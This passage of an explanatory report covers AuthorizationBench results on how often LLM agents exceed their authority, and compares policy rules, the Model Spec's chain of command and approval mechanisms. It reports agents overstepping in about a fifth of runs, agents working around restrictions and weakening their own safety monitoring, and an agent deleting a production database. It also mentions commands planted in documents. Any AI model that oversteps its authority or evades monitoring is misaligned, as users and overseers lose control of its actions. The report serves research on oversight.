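Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each with low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). They ran all 24 configurations on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing Claude's judgments, and agreed with them on completion in all 100 runs and on authority in 97.

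### How often the agents overstepped

| | Within authority | Exceeded authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 5,118 (74.6%) | 1,209 (17.6%) | 6,327 (92.2%) |
| Not completed | 431 (6.3%) | 106 (1.5%) | 537 (7.8%) |
| Total | 5,549 (80.8%) | 1,315 (19.2%) | 6,864 |

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, 10.5%, with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6%, with the same effort and harness. Across the 24 configurations, how often agents exceeded their authority was uncorrelated with how often they finished tasks.

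The overall figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary work, because every task is based on a known failure or a variation on one and includes pressure to overstep. But it may miss some violations, since it counts only the actions listed in O.

More reasoning made almost no difference on average. The agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs with low reasoning effort and 19.1% with high effort. But the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

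Zhang and colleagues compared malicious and benign pressure using 87 pairs of tasks, with one kind of pressure in each version. The agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%), possibly because the models have learned to distrust commands planted in documents but not urgent items or convenient shortcuts. The tests of Progent, TraceGrant and AGENTCAP mostly measured protection against planted commands, so their low attack rates are weak evidence about these everyday failures.

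Whether the forbidden action caused harm mattered less. In 91 other pairs, the action caused direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, in only one version. The rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An evaluation that measures only damage would miss the harmless cases, where the user has also lost control of the agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, and did so all three times in 63.6% of cases. If failures were random, the second figure would be about 43% (0.757³). Failures therefore concentrate in particular combinations of agent and task, so a company whose agent does the same work every month could find many of the risky jobs by testing each one a few times.

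### Does asking the user help?

In 31.8% of runs, the agent asked the user at least one question before finishing. It exceeded its authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain.

This association doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked in runs where they were more careful generally, or where the task made the boundary easier to notice. Either could lower the violation rate even if the user's answer had no effect.

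The timing of the questions also makes the result hard to interpret. There were 313 runs in which the agent both asked a question at some point and exceeded its authority. In 214 of them, every question came after the first violation, too late to prevent it. Suppose these 214 runs are counted with those in which the agent never asked:

| | Runs | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and not only after a violation | 2,034 | 99 (4.9%) |
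| Never asked, or asked only after a violation | 4,830 | 1,216 (25.2%) |

This comparison unfairly makes asking look far more effective. An agent that oversteps at its third step has had only two earlier steps in which to ask, while an agent that never oversteps has the whole run. The effect estimated from the same data can be modest or very large, depending on how one counts.

The simulated user is also easier to consult than a real one. It always answers, its preferences are clear, and repeated questions don't wear it out. Zhang and colleagues write that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit. An experiment could randomly require some agents to ask before certain steps, then compare them with agents doing the same tasks without that requirement.

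### Knowing what to forbid

The list O resembles the prohibitions in a policy, and the criteria C resemble an obligation that the agent can fulfil in several ways. But each list in AuthorizationBench was written after somebody had reported the failure, whereas a company writing a policy has to think of the forbidden action before an agent takes it.

Under default deny, the policy's author has to foresee only the legitimate actions. In the forum case, a policy that allows only reading would block the reply even if no one had foreseen it, but it would also block the agent from posting when it had a good reason to.

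This works less well if the proper and improper actions use the same tool. In another task, a performer asks the agent to send show dates to a booking agent. O lists sending the whole export of the performer's records, which includes unreleased recordings and guest lists. A rule about who may receive email would allow both messages. In one run, the agent sent the dates with the venue, city and ticket tier, plus a short memo. The human annotator considered this a violation and the model judge did not, even though the forbidden action was written down. Someone writing the rule could settle the matter by listing the fields the agent may send, but would have to anticipate the question.

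Policy languages can handle some of the pressures better than others. If two of the user's authorisations conflict, a rule priority can decide between them. To catch old instructions that no longer apply, the company can give each instruction an expiry date or check that it is still in force, as UCON does for approvals during a payment. But one kind of pressure involves an unwritten social norm that changes while the instruction stays the same, and a decision point has no attribute to check until somebody writes the norm down.

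Agents in real use have also had enough access to take actions that nobody intended. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

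### Defaults, priorities and questions in the Model Spec

R8 covers cases the company didn't foresee. The agent should serve the company's interest where no rule applies, and it should ask when unsure. AI developers can't foresee every case either, and they have to plan for all their users at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about how their models should act, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models.

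OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The spec now starts from five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

Its priorities take the form of a chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this chain fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) set out the levels in an earlier version:

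| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override the Spec's own rules at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI | A message from OpenAI |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | An explicit instruction from that company |
| User | The person using it | An explicit instruction from the user or the developer |
| Guideline | The Spec | An explicit instruction, or just the context |
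| No authority | Tool results and quoted text | |

For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides a guideline against swearing, even without mentioning swearing. For the invoice agent, the company's rules would be developer instructions, and the treasurer's messages would be user instructions. The words "urgent, pay first" on a supplier's invoice would have no authority.

Under the 2025 version, the model sets an instruction aside if it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher instruction, if a later instruction at the same level replaces it, or if the model suspects it is a mistake. A policy language can express part of this. Rei's rule priorities and AOPL's preferences can rank the levels, and a timestamp can show which of two instructions is later. But applying "implied intent" and "suspects" requires judging what somebody meant. A formal version would need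 another component to make that judgement and pass the result to the decision point as a fact.

The new version also has more guidance on when to ask. Mowshowitz reports that if a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover every reading. It should check with the user if the user might not endorse the request on reflection, or if a new opportunity comes up that the user might want. An early-payment discount is such an opportunity, so an agent that followed the Spec would tell the treasurer about it. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision.

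This is narrower than R8, which could let an agent act on its own view of the company's interest. But the Spec doesn't make the agent ask about everything. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new part on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend. If the treasurer has accepted every discount this year, that is some evidence that they would accept the next one. On Mowshowitz's reading, the model should use such context without overgeneralising from it, so an agent might reasonably treat a much larger discount from a new supplier as a different case.

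OpenAI now also lets users explicitly switch off the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. It used to be a root-level principle, which nobody could override, and is now a user-level one. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he cites an AI model's assessment that it makes little difference in practice.

He describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the latest revision has widened the gap. This difference affects how much of each document anyone could translate into a policy language. The Spec's levels and defaults already resemble ranked rules. A description of good character leaves more of the priorities, and more of the decisions about when to ask, to the model's judgement, so a decision point has less to evaluate. R8 contains both kinds of instruction, since "ask when unsure" specifies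 an action, while "serve the company's interest" sets an aim without specifying the actions.

Neither kind of document ensures compliance by itself. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the Spec describes desired behaviour, and quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. On OpenAI's measure of compliance, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

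### Writing R8 as a rule

The company could replace part of R8 with formal rules about discounts. Suppose a supplier offers 2% off a 4,000-euro invoice if the agent pays within ten days. The company saves 80 euros. If it pays on day 10 instead of day 30 and could otherwise have earned 4% a year on the money, it loses about 9 euros of interest:

3,920 × 0.04 × 20/365 ≈ 8.60

In AOPL, the company could write:

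```
d1: normally obl(take_discount(I))   if saving(I) > lost_interest(I)
d2: normally ¬obl(take_discount(I))  if displaces_due_invoice(I)
prefer(d2, d1)
```

The agent must take a discount that is worth more than the lost interest, unless the early payment would use up the daily limit and leave another supplier unpaid on its thirtieth day. The rules give the same result every time, and an auditor can check them against the record. OpenAI gives a similar reason for including defaults in the Spec. A model could in theory derive many of them from higher principles, but doing so on the fly is impractical and makes its behaviour harder to predict.

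The rules also turn R8's "should" into "must", because AOPL has no weaker kind of obligation, and they cover only the considerations somebody thought to include. Suppose the company is disputing the quality of the supplier's last delivery and would rather wait for a response before paying. An agent that has read the correspondence might see that paying early is unwise, but the rules would oblige it to do so until the company adds a third default for disputes. A model working from prose can take the dispute into account, but it could also give the dispute too much weight and lose 80 euros unnecessarily.

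"Ask when unsure" is easier to formalise, at least on paper. If p is the probability that the agent's choice is wrong, L the cost of a wrong choice and c the cost of a question, a simple rule is:

ask if p × L > c

If a wrong choice costs 80 euros and a question takes 5 euros' worth of the treasurer's time, the agent should ask whenever p is above 5/80, or about 6%. The company can raise or lower the number of questions by changing c. But the agent has to estimate p, and a model that hasn't noticed the dispute may put it close to zero. The company could also require the agent to ask whenever AOPL finds a gap in the rules, which would be safe but tiresome if gaps are common.

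### Inferred intent and stated intent

If the rules leave gaps, somebody or something has to work out what the user wants. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, distinguish two approaches. In one, a model infers the user's intent from the request and checks each action against it. In the other, people state their intent through policies, approvals and limits on what the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems in April 2026 and counted how many used each mechanism:

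| Mechanism | Who supplies the intent | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on files, services or networks | People | 16 |
| Approval of individual actions | People | 15 |
| Written policies | People | 14 |
| Trust labels on data | People | 0 |
| Checking actions against the user's request | A model | 0 |

One reason to infer permissions is that a user can't list them all before an agent starts, because the agent meets new sub-goals as it works. Many decisions also depend on the meaning of an action, which a list of forbidden commands doesn't capture. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the project uses them. With inference, the user also doesn't have to do anything extra.

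Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that human statements are more fundamental. But a request is often too imprecise to judge actions against. "Read the file and follow its instructions", for example, authorises whatever an attacker has written in the file. Sometimes the request lacks the necessary information, and even a perfect model can't recover it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. By contrast, a program can, without guessing what anyone meant, apply a rule that allows reading only within a project folder.

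Wang and colleagues also treat the survey as evidence, since developers who worked independently all chose to involve people. This is their weakest argument, because adoption shows what companies were willing to ship by April 2026, not that it works well. Limits and approval prompts are also familiar and comparatively easy to build. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the current versions as broken. One coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and users stop reading them. Each click on "always allow" widens the agent's access, and nothing narrows it again. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in 2025, which they attribute to limits that were too broad.

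A stated rule can also be clear and still not express what the user wants. The rule about the project folder lets the agent read every file in it, including a colleague's salary review that has nothing to do with the task. AuthorizationBench measures this failure. When people write their policies in ordinary language, as most users of production systems do, the model has to interpret them, so it still has to infer what they allow.

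Wang and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. A model can filter out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions and leave the rest to a person. Some systems that derive permissions from a request already work roughly like this, asking for confirmation when they are uncertain. For the invoice agent, the company could state R1 to R7 as rules and let the model handle R8 and ask the treasurer in doubtful cases.

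That arrangement depends on the agent recognising which cases are doubtful. On the same 286 AuthorizationBench tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user something before finishing in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. If a company lets the model decide when to ask, how often the agent asks will therefore depend heavily on which model the company buys. The company can reduce this difference by specifying some cases in which the agent must ask, such as before sending any message to a supplier or making any payment whose amount differs from the invoice.
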